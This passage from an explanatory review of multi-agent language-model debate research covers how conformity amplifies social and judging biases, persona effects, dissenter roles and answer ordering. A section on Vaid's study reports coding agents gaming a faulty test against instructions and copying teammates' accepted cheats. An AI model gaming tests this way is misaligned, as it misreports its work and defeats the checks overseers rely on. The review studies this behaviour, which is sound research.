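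Most of these conditions depend on which answer is right, and the people running a debate usually don't know that. They can still check how strongly the first answers agree. Debate can change the result when the first answers are split. Unanimous answers may reflect either knowledge or a shared misconception, and in all three theories, agents can't tell which by reading more copies of the same answer.

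## How do social and judging biases grow in a group?

A group of agents can turn a slight social or judging bias into a nearly unanimous choice, much as it can entrench a wrong move in a game. Researchers have seen biases grow when agents assign tasks, give investment advice and judge other models' answers. The evidence is clearest for agents that see each other's choices but are given no reasons for them. Several other results lack a comparison with agents that reconsider alone.

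### A model borrowed from magnets

In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Maya Okawa adapts a model that physicists use for magnets. Each atom in a magnet tends to point the same way as its neighbors, and heat disturbs the alignment. In the adapted model, agents replace atoms, and randomness in their answers replaces heat.

Suppose that agents choose between two options. The group's lean, m, is the share choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is an even split. Leaving out chance variation, the lean in the next round is

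m(t+1) = tanh[(λz·m(t) + h)/T]

Here h is each agent's own bias, λ is conformity (how strongly one peer's choice pulls an agent), z is the number of peers an agent sees, and T is randomness, which Okawa controls through the sampling temperature. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It appears here because of how a language model picks its words. If x is the total pull toward the first option, λz·m + h, the odds of choosing that option are e^(2x/T) to 1, so when T is small, even a slight pull toward an option makes an agent much more likely to choose it.

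With λz = 1, h = 0.1 and an even split at the start, the lean at T = 0.5 grows from 0.20 after the first step to 0.53, 0.85 and 0.96. It levels off at about 0.97, where 99% of agents choose the favored option. At T = 2, it grows from 0.05 to 0.07 and 0.09 and levels off at about 0.10, a split of 55 to 45. Agents that saw no peers would choose the favored option 60% of the time at T = 0.5 and 52.5% of the time at T = 2. Less randomness makes even a lone agent more biased, but most of the growth at T = 0.5 comes from contact with other agents.

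If agents have no bias of their own, each round multiplies a small lean in the group by about λz/T. With λz = 1, a lean that arises by chance doubles each round at T = 0.5 and halves at T = 2. A lean therefore grows only when λz/T is greater than 1. In that case, even unbiased agents end up mostly agreeing, and a slight individual bias can determine what they agree on.

In the formula, pull depends on the number of peers, not their proportion, so a majority of 60 to 40 pulls ten times as hard as one of 6 to 4. Real agents may not behave this way.

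### Why small groups change gradually

The sharp threshold exists only in very large groups. In a group of 1,000, one agent's change of mind moves the lean by 0.002, and chance variation is around 0.03. In a group of 11, one agent moves it by 0.18, and chance variation is around 0.30. Just below the threshold, a small group can reach near-agreement by luck, and just above it, luck can keep the group divided or send it to the other side. Averaged over many runs, agreement rises smoothly as the temperature falls. Okawa's theory predicts the same smoothing when each agent sees only a few peers.

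Agents in a small group will also agree to some extent by chance, even if they don't influence each other. Okawa measures how far a group leans toward one option, regardless of which option it is, so 11 agents tossing fair coins would score 0.25 on average. Only scores well above that are evidence of bias or conformity.

### Groups that stay opposed to their own bias

The formula also implies that conformity can outweigh the agents' own bias. In the example with T = 0.5, if slightly more than 60% of the agents start on the side that each would slightly disfavor alone, the group settles at −0.93, with over 96% of agents on that side.

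De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) observed this with real models in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They had agents from nine models choose between two opinions on each of 100 topics while showing them the other agents' opinions. The chance of choosing an opinion followed a tanh curve for almost all models and topics. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that began evenly split came to favor gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. When 90% began in favor of classification by biological sex, virtually all groups stayed on that side. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the groups always returned to renewable energy. By their estimate, groups can get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the topics with Gemma, 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

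De Marzo and colleagues call such a group misaligned, meaning only that it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach if it started evenly split. They also had to impose the unusual starting positions, because copies of one model that answer separately will rarely begin with 90% against their own preference. But outsiders can push them there. The 50 Gemma agents adopted the opinion of 35 added agents that never changed their minds, and kept it after those agents left. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) likewise found in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* that a small percentage of persistently extreme agents shifted the opinions of the rest.

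### Neutral symbols and gendered tasks

Okawa tested the theory on two tasks with no correct answer. In one, agents chose between the symbols O and I. In the other, they read a workplace scenario and assigned its first task to either Jane or John. After answering alone, each agent saw a list of the others' choices, without reasons, and updated its own. Okawa varied the temperature and also made one option more or less likely through a setting that adjusts the model's score for a particular word.

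The results for GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 resembled the theoretical curves for a small group. A strong individual bias produced near-complete agreement at almost any temperature, while a weak one did so only at low temperatures. In the Jane-and-John task, Llama 405B reached near-complete agreement within a few rounds.

Agreement in the last round doesn't show that the agents influenced one another, since copies of a model at a temperature near 0 would agree without any contact. The growth from round to round is better evidence, although the study has no control in which agents reconsider alone.

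Okawa also estimated each model's bias and conformity from how its groups moved between rounds. In the gendered task, Llama models and the basic version of Qwen3 235B had little bias but did conform, and DeepSeek-V3 conformed the most. The GPT models had negative conformity, meaning they tended to move away from their peers' choices. This is hard to reconcile with the strong agreement among GPT-4.1 Nano agents at low temperatures, unless most of that agreement came from the lack of randomness.

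"Bias" in this experiment means a preference for one name. A group that gave every first task to Jane would count as strongly biased whether the task was organizing the catering or running the company. The experiment shows how a preference between a man and a woman can spread, but it doesn't measure stereotyping.

### Investment advice and judging

Two further experiments are closer to real uses. In the first, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed a way to invest $10,000 and revised the proposal over seven rounds. Bias was the share of money in US assets. In the second, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared 148 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer from each model, and bias was the copies' tendency to prefer their own model's answer.

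At temperatures below 0.5, the groups settled on a biased choice within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, the initial bias had less effect, investment returns were better, and the judges agreed more often with human ratings.

It isn't obvious what an unbiased result would be on either measure. US companies make up more than half of the global stock market by value, so a well-diversified portfolio would hold many of them. A GPT-4 judge that prefers GPT-4's answers may be right, since they are often better than GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's preference for its own answers is stronger evidence of bias. The investment returns cover only about five weeks, from December 7, 2025 to January 12, 2026. All 50 runs faced the same market, so repeating the debate can't show whether the less biased portfolios would do better in another period.

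### Ways to weaken the agreement

According to the formula, designers can keep a small bias from growing by raising T or lowering λ or z. Okawa found that agreement weakened when each agent saw fewer of the others' choices. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports that denser communication between agents generally increased stereotyping, as did competition. In a debate about facts, however, less contact would also slow the spread of a right answer.

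Okawa also let agents see one another's confidence. This raised conformity according to the paper's text but lowered it according to the figure caption, so the direction of the effect is unclear. In Zhu and colleagues' theory, confidence helps when it accompanies right answers, which gives no guidance for a choice between Jane and John.

Mixing models reduced agreement in one small test with three agents at a temperature of 1.2. Groups of three copies of the same model had leans between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the model and on how far Okawa pushed one option. A group of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek-V3 stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Okawa predicted the mixed group's behavior using values fitted only to the single-model groups, which tests the theory better than fitting a curve to the mixed group's own data.

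Mixing works in the theory because agents with different biases respond differently to the same lean in the group. With λz = 1 and T = 0.5, a large group of unbiased agents would drift toward one side. If half had a bias of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the group would stay evenly split, because each half would mostly keep its own preference. But mixing models can't cancel a bias they all share.

Okawa also gave agents in the same group different temperatures. In the investment task, a group with two agents at each of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 had a bias score of 0.898, compared with 0.918 when all agents were at 1.5. In the judging task, a wider mix lowered the score from 0.895 to 0.876 and raised agreement with human ratings from 86.9% to 87.8%. These differences are too close to the statistical error to be firm evidence, and most of the bias remained.

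### Four biases of model judges

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested four judging biases besides a judge's preference for its own model. A judge scored two answers, a critic responded, and the judge could then revise its scores. This exchange ran for up to three rounds. They tried nine pairings of judge and critic, using R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

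The researchers measured each bias by changing one thing that shouldn't affect the verdict and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. The table shows averages across the nine pairings, tested on 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots.

| Bias | Change | Same verdict, judge alone | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap the two answers | 79.1% | 70.3% | 70.5% |
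| Verbosity | Make one answer longer but no better | 72.9% | 65.3% | 65.8% |
| Bandwagon | Add that most people prefer one answer | 74.6% | 70.6% | 71.4% |
| Chain-of-thought | Ask the judge to work through the task first | 81.9% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

Consistency fell on all four tests in the first round and barely recovered in later rounds. A second set of 439 pairs gave similar results. Larger models also became less consistent. When copies of DeepSeek-V3 debated each other, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap fell from 82.1% to 71.5% in the first round.

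Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies the biases, but consistency also falls when verdicts become more random. A judge that tossed a coin would have no preference for either position, yet it would change half of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Lukassen and colleagues subtracted such chance changes in their tests of single judges, but Ma and colleagues did not. Their prompt also encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which could change a verdict for reasons unrelated to the four biases. A verdict that changes after more reasoning may also be an improvement.

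Another of their experiments partly answers these objections for position bias. They replaced the critic with a version of Qwen1.5-32B modified so that answer order couldn't affect it. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict when the answers swapped places 81.7% of the time in round 1 and 83.1% in round 3. The figure was 79.3% without a critic, and it fell to 64.8% by round 3 when the critic was another copy of GPT-4o-mini. A critic therefore doesn't necessarily make a judge inconsistent, and much of the drop probably comes from the critic's own sensitivity to order.

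Ma and colleagues also tested a meta-judge. Several models judge the answers separately, and another model reads their judgments and either picks the best one or writes its own. The meta-judge's consistency was usually within about two percentage points of a single judge's, with a small but statistically significant drop overall, mostly when it read only two judgments. When it read four, it could be more consistent than a single judge. On the second set of pairs, GPT-4o-mini's verdict stayed the same after a swap 79.3% of the time when it judged alone and 85.4% when it wrote a verdict from four judgments. The first judges never read one another's verdicts, so they can't pass biases to one another before the meta-judge compares their judgments.

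### Gender stereotypes in task assignment

Borah and Mihalcea (2024), in *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, measured stereotyping more directly than Okawa did. They used 111 scenarios, each with three or four characters and the same number of tasks. Some tasks were stereotypically male, such as fixing computers, and others stereotypically female, such as organizing a schedule. Each agent played one character and knew only the group members' names and genders. Each agent first assigned all the tasks on its own. The agents then discussed the assignments for two rounds before making a final assignment.

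The bias score is the share of assignments that follow the stereotype minus the share that reverse it. A score of 1 means every assignment follows the stereotype, and 0 means the two kinds are equally common.

| Model | Single answer, no characters to play | Agents before discussion | After discussion | Before, with a private goal | After, with a private goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
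| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

All three models became more biased during the discussion, but by very different amounts. Mistral-7B's bias score rose by only 0.01 in the ordinary version. The largest increases came from the version with a private goal, in which the researchers secretly told every agent to claim the same task. This instruction forced unusual first assignments, which lowered the starting scores. The discussion then mostly undid the instruction's effect rather than strengthening an existing bias. GPT-4's starting score in this version is also doubtful, because the published shares of stereotypical, reversed and neutral assignments add up to 117%.

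GPT-4 stereotyped most when it answered once, without discussion. Playing a character seems to have lowered this bias at first, and discussion then brought part of it back. As in Okawa's experiments, there was no control in which agents revised their answers alone.

Borah and Mihalcea also reduced the bias by training GPT-3.5 on examples of biased and unbiased assignments and having it check its own first assignment for stereotypes. Together, these steps lowered the bias score to 0.01 on new scenarios. The same kind of self-check made GPT-4 overcorrect, and it reversed the stereotypes more often than it followed them.

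More recent work finds larger effects in other kinds of agent systems. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* reports that communication between agents more than tripled stereotyping in the worst cases. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) finds that bias grows across a wide range of designs, even when single agents show very little, and attributes the growth to later agents uncritically building on what earlier ones wrote.

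### Biases that a first answer doesn't reveal

A group can even develop a preference that its members don't seem to have. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Agents remembered their last five turns, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger group. Each group came to use a single letter, whether its agents were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or of one of three Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

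Some letters won far more often than others, though every letter should have won equally often if the agents had no preferences. On their first turn, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-2-70B agents showed no detectable preference among the ten letters. The two Llama 3 models did show one, but even with these models, a letter that agents seldom chose at first could become a frequent winner.

How agents respond to past turns explains this. In a version with only the letters M and Q, agents nearly always kept a letter that had just worked and dropped one that had just failed. After two failures, however, they favored M. Agents with one such history chose M 84.8% of the time, while agents with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1% of the time. M therefore spread more easily. The model had this bias from the beginning, but it appeared only when an agent had a history to respond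 to, so a test that asks each agent a single question would miss it.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with pairs of words such as "her" and "his". To simulate large groups, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences, but in groups of 24, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4 settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his". With "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

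Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. In small groups, chance early on often decided the outcome, much as Okawa's theory predicts for small debates.

The naming game differs from a debate because it rewards agents for matching each other, whereas debaters are supposed to look for the best answer. Choosing the word "his" also doesn't harm anyone. The game can show that group preferences are hard to predict from single answers, but not that a hiring panel of agents would discriminate.

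### Simulated political debates

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), three agents exchanged arguments about abortion, gun laws, immigration and a polluting factory. One played a Republican, one a Democrat and one an American with no stated politics, whom the other two tried to persuade. Most debates used Llama 3.2, and others used GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek R1 or Qwen 2.5. After each of ten rounds, Mistral 7B rated how strongly each agent agreed with a statement about the topic.

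Republican agents generally moved toward the other two, while Democrats and neutral agents stayed near their starting positions. The neutral agents were usually closer to the Democrats, and this lean didn't depend on which partisan used the same underlying model as they did.

Part of the Republican shift came from the last prompt. Republican agents moved toward the Democrats when the researchers announced closing statements, but kept moving to the right on most topics when the debate went on without that announcement. The shift also varied by topic. On gun laws, the Republican softened at first and then became more opposed to restrictions. On the factory, all three agents agreed from the start that the city shouldn't build it.

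Two agents from the same party rarely made each other more extreme. But when a neutral agent joined them, Republican agents' positions hardened on immigration, and Democratic agents' positions hardened on guns and abortion. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Choi, Kim and colleagues, covers a larger set of more than 2,500 debates, in which agents that started out neutral on contentious topics took sides as the discussion went on.

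These experiments can show how a model behaves when it plays a partisan. If a Republican agent becomes more liberal, it may have been persuaded, or the model may just be failing to maintain the role. Mistral 7B's ratings could themselves be politically slanted, and each topic had only ten runs. Most importantly, nobody relies on these agents to make decisions. To learn whether debate makes a deployed system politically biased, researchers would have to give the system a real task, such as summarizing a bill, and compare the results with and without debate.

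### Cheating that spreads between coding agents

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another without debating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete, so agents that made the faulty test pass anyway were cheating. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a far newer model than those in most debate studies.

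When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then read the record still cheated.

Agents copy a teammate's cheat partly out of conformity and partly because they learn what works. A successful cheat gives an agent a method and also suggests that the system will let it through. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, without showing them a cheat, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and were not told this. Having a peer set the example made a fairly small difference. Agents repeated a cheat in all 84 cases when it came from a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when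 Vaid presented it as their own earlier work.

Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors, but not whether that code had been accepted or rejected. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of warned agents cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

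Not every model followed the example. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But Vaid notes that in another group's experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's resistance may depend on its version and on the task.

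## Do assigned roles help?

Assigned roles sometimes improve a debate, but most of the gains in controlled tests are small, and some popular roles make the results worse. Personas lower the accuracy of small models. An agent told to disagree can keep others from copying a wrong majority, but it may also lead the group away from a good answer. Instructions that lead agents to a better method have worked well in strategy games, where they also help an agent working alone.

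### What a role is supposed to change

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so designers use roles to make the copies behave differently. Designers do this in three main ways.

A persona gives an agent a character or profession, in the hope that a "doctor" and a "lawyer" will draw on different knowledge and start with different answers. A stance tells an agent how to treat the other answers, for example by criticizing them or by opposing the majority as a devil's advocate. The agent's job is to stop the group from agreeing too soon, which it can do without ideas of its own. A method tells an agent how to approach the problem. In a game of Nim, one agent could work backward from the last object while another checks every legal move. They could both still be wrong, but probably for different reasons.

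### Personas lower the accuracy of small models

Ferreira and colleagues tested personas on the 23 small open models from their comparison of debate and voting. Their teams used 50 deliberately strange personas, such as a Zen master who communicates in koans. To measure how different the personas in a team are, they turned the sentence assigning each one into a list of numbers taken from the model itself. They then calculated the similarity of each pair and took the determinant of the resulting table. If all three pairs in a team have the same similarity s, the determinant is

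(1 − s)²(1 + 2s)

Three near-copies with a similarity of 0.95 score 0.007. Three personas with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.5, and three unrelated ones score 1.

For each model, they ranked all 19,600 possible trios and tested eleven of them, from the most alike to the most varied. Each debate had three agents and two rounds of exchange. The table shows the average results for the two extremes.

| Task | One agent | Debate without personas | Debate, near-identical personas | Debate, very different personas |
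|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (% correct) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (% correct) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 71.0 | 73.9 |
| Biographies (% of checkable claims) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 51.8 |

Giving agents near-identical personas lowers a debate's score by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, enough to put it below a single agent. A lack of variety can't explain this, because agents without personas are even more alike. Playing any character seems to hurt performance, and Ferreira and colleagues call this loss a "persona tax". Very different personas recover part of the loss, but on CommonsenseQA the debate still scores 4.4 points lower than it does without personas.

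Within a model, teams with more varied personas also disagreed no more in their first answers than teams with similar ones, although variety was meant to increase disagreement. Variety still helped, but Ferreira and colleagues don't establish why. One possibility is that three similar personas can all be equally distracting, while a varied trio is more likely to include a harmless one.

Ordinary professions may work better as roles than characters such as Zen masters. Ferreira and colleagues also wrote 50 milder personas, such as a meticulous analyst, but used them only for early calibration. In Du and colleagues' original experiments, giving GPT-3.5 agents different professions raised the MMLU score by three points. Choi and colleagues found that professional personas helped on medical questions but not on arithmetic. One possible explanation is that naming a profession helps a model retrieve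 relevant knowledge, which arithmetic requires little of. If so, the benefit comes from relevance rather than variety, and three doctors might do as well on medical questions as a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer.

### Personas can bring in prejudice

A persona can also affect how much influence an agent has. Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, gave agents a gender or race and measured whether other agents treated them differently. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on two tasks. In one, agents with different answers to a graduate-level science question tried to agree on one. In the other, agents tried to change another agent's mind about a claim, such as that police officers should have to wear body cameras.

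The researchers wrote the opening messages in advance and then swapped the personas, so that the same argument came once from a "man" and once from a "woman". In one example, two agents disagree about the entropy of a black hole. The man adopts the woman's answer in both versions, so the pair ends up with the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other.

The first experiments paired an agent that had a persona with one that had none. On average, the plain agent gave way 6.7 percentage points more often to the most trusted persona than to the least trusted. White and male personas were generally the least trusted. With GPT-4o, White personas persuaded their partner 66.4% of the time, at least 9.9 points less often than personas of any other race. In the science task, male and White personas were also quicker than average to adopt their partner's answer.

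The differences persisted in longer exchanges. After five rounds with GPT-4o or Gemini, Black agents persuaded White agents nearly 10 points more often than the reverse. With DeepSeek-V3, the gap grew from 20 points in the first round to 24 in the fifth. With Gemini, the gap grew from 10 to 27 points as more persuaders joined.

Agents also favored their own group. The table shows how often they gave way to persuaders of any race and to persuaders of their own race.

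| Model | Persuader of any race | Persuader of the same race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.9% | 79.2% |

Each persona appears equally often on both sides of these averages, so differences in how persuasive or easily persuaded the personas are can't explain the gap on their own. The effect was weaker on science questions, and for race it reversed with Gemini.

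These biases can change whether the group is right. Among GPT-4o groups that reached agreement, final accuracy was 10% higher when Black agents started with the right answer and White agents with the wrong one than with the personas swapped.

Li and colleagues compare the results to public distrust of elites and to people's habit of siding with their own group. Some of the results may have simpler explanations. The prompt told each agent to mirror the "knowledge and abilities" of its persona, which encourages a model to act out stereotypes, and training against common prejudices could have made the models overcorrect. Hiding personas from the other agents might remove the differences in trust, but each agent would still know its own persona and might give way more or less easily because of it. Few people would assign a race to an agent that solves science problems, so the risk is greater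 in simulated juries, focus groups and citizen panels, which depend on such personas.

### Even a wrong dissenter can reduce conformity

A devil's advocate can be useful even when it is wrong. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the room had given it. The researchers tested Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model first answered factual questions alone. The researchers then repeated the questions it had answered correctly, this time after a scripted conversation in which up to nine participants all chose the same wrong answer.

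All four models sometimes adopted the wrong answer, and Llama 3 did so more often as the number of participants grew. The researchers then added one more participant, who chose a different wrong answer. Conformity fell considerably in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and less in Mistral and Qwen2, which had resisted the majority better from the start. The dissenter did not support the right answer, so it must have helped by breaking the others' unanimity.

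Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the list of identical answers with one sentence saying that all the participants had chosen B. This also reduced conformity, even though the information was the same. These models therefore seem to react partly to repeated text, and a dissenter may help partly by interrupting the repetition.

In these tests, the model already had the right answer and only had to keep it. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents that started out wrong, and a single correct peer did little to help them when the other three peers shared a wrong answer. The two experiments used different models and prompts, but together they suggest that a lone dissenter is better at protecting right answers than at correcting a shared mistake.

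### A dissenter on a medical team

In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate devil's advocate for medical questions, which they called the "catfish agent". They had noticed that agents playing medical experts often settled on a diagnosis without real discussion. The name comes from a story about fishermen who put a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep them moving.

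A moderator first rates how difficult the case is. In a simple case, the catfish agent only reviews the moderator's diagnosis. In a harder one, it joins a group of experts, watches for weak reasoning and raises objections. In the hardest cases, it moves between several teams and chooses its own specialty. It asks gentle questions when agreement is tentative and challenges the group openly when everyone agrees too quickly.

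The researchers tested which parts matter by removing some of them and running the rest with GPT-4o on 100 hard questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last column covers only the 30 to 43 questions that the moderator rated as intermediate.

| Setup | Correct | Cases without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No catfish agent | 36% | 61.8% |
| Reviews the moderator only | 39% | 51.5% |
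| Joins the team only | 44% | 33.3% |
| Does both, in a neutral tone | 45% | 23.3% |
| Does both, with an adjusted tone | 50% | 17.1% |

The full design scored 14 points higher than the team without a dissenter. With so few questions, the five-point gain from adjusting the tone could easily be due to chance. On the same questions, a vote among GPT-4o's answers scored 37%, and AFlow, a program that searches for a good sequence of prompts, scored 48%.

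The test questions favor a dissenter because they come from a benchmark whose designers selected hard questions partly by how badly models did on them. On the hard questions from PubMedQA, which have three possible answers, random guessing would score about 33%. GPT-4o alone scored only 9%, and with the catfish agent it scored 37%. When a model's first answer is nearly always wrong, anything that makes it change its answer will raise its score. The same objections might lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the first answer is usually right. Wang and colleagues also didn't limit their system and the alternatives to the same amount of computation.

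### Agreeable and disagreeable agents

Designers can also vary how willing agents are to agree. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight versions of an agent's instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. They tested every combination in debates between two agents, using Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B with its long reasoning mode turned off.

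Two Qwen agents without assigned roles scored 83.62% on CommonsenseQA. With roles, pairs scored between 81.98%, for two peacemakers, and 83.87%. The best of the 45 role combinations gained only a quarter of a percentage point, or about three questions out of 1,221. A single Qwen agent scored 85.50%, higher than any of the pairs.

Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, because a debate needs some agents that object and some that will accept a good objection. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Picking the best of many combinations on the same questions favors those that scored well by chance. Also, when Qwen debated Llama on CommonsenseQA, the best pair was two troublemakers, which scored 82.06%, compared with 81.00% without instructions. The finding that two very agreeable agents debate badly is more dependable.

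Adding a judge to a two-agent debate raised accuracy, but telling the judge to be more or less agreeable made little difference. On 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, two Qwen agents scored 66.6% without a judge and 71.1% when a third Qwen agent chose between their answers. Three Qwen agents debating without a judge scored 72.1%, and adding a judge raised this only to 72.8%. The judge may have helped the pair mainly by breaking ties, which a third debater can also do.

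### Strict and lenient judges

In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a strict judge and a lenient one don't balance each other out when grading essays or summaries, as they might be expected to. They asked six models to score 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries from 1 to 5. The models were GPT-4o-mini, three versions of Gemma 3 (up to 27 billion parameters) and two of Qwen3.5 (also up to 27 billion). In the debate, a strict and a lenient copy of the same model read each other's scores and reasons over four rounds, and a program averaged their final scores.

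The table gives averages over the six models. The error is the square root of the average squared difference from the human score, so lower is better. Rank agreement is 1 if the model puts the texts in the same order as the human raters and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Setup | Mean essay score | Essay error | Essay rank agreement | Summary error | Summary rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
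| One neutral judge | 3.35 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Debate, two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Debate, strict and lenient | 2.90 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Same, with scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

Human raters gave the essays 3.49 on average. The strict judge pulled the joint score well below this, and well below the midpoint of the scores the strict and lenient judges gave alone. The lenient judge evidently made most of the concessions, perhaps because a strict judge can point to a particular flaw, while a lenient one can often say only that the rest is fine. Sharing only the reasons, without the scores, made matters worse, so the judges weren't simply adjusting to each other's numbers.

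Song and colleagues blame the unequal roles more than the exchange. This fits the results on summaries, where two neutral judges did almost as well as one. But on the essays, about 30% of the increase in error and two-thirds of the loss in rank agreement remained when both judges were neutral. A strict judge working alone ranked the essays nearly as well as a neutral one but scored them lower, which a user could fix by adding a constant. The debate also made the ranking worse, so adding a constant would not fully correct its scores.

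Roles also don't guarantee that judges make different mistakes. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a panel of three agents, all built on the same model, that checked whether evidence supported statements. The agents played a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and the errors of the last two were especially correlated. Compared with a single agent, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points higher to 4.4 points lower on six benchmarks. The single agent used a different version of the model, so these differences can't be attributed to the debate alone. Putting the skeptic first raised accuracy by 5.83 points in one test and 5.00 in a repeat. But this was one of seven changes Ji tried, and the first result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of changes tried.

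### The last answer has the most influence

The order in which agents read answers can matter even if no agent has a role. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* as a study of role allocation, but they gave all their agents the same instructions. They changed the order of the ten answers that each agent read before revising its own. In a setup called Truth Last, a program with the answer key put the right answers at the end.

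The table shows the percentage of correct answers on logic and geometry puzzles after one exchange.

| Model and task | One agent | Vote | Ordinary debate | Right answers last | Most popular answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 42.0 | 54.0 | 41.2 | 64.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, geometry | 27.2 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 48.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic | 52.4 | 60.2 | 70.4 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
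| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometry | 62.4 | 74.0 | 65.2 | 89.6 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, logic | 70.0 | 82.4 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 89.2 |

Moving the right answers to the end raised accuracy by up to 24.4 points over ordinary debate. The agents read the same answers either way, so the gain reflects the answers' position rather than better reasoning. Wrong answers also have more influence when they come last. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B read 40 right answers followed by a growing number of wrong ones. About 20 wrong answers were enough to change the outcome half of the time.

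In real use, the right answers aren't known, so Zhang and colleagues use agreement as a proxy for correctness. The program scores each answer by how likely the other agents are to give the same one, and puts the highest-scoring answer last. If five agents answer A, A, B, C and D, each A matches one other answer and the rest match none, so an A goes last.

This recovers only part of the gain. For Qwen2.5-3B on geometry, knowing the truth added 22.8 points and using agreement added 3.2. On both geometry and logic, using agreement still scored slightly below a vote. Agreement is the same information a vote uses, and it fails in the same cases. If most agents share a mistake, the program gives that mistake the most influential position.

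Order is also a hidden variable in debates that assign roles. If a critic always speaks last, its influence may come as much from its position as from its criticism. Shuffling the order for each agent would at least prevent one role from always having that advantage.

### Asking agents to use different methods

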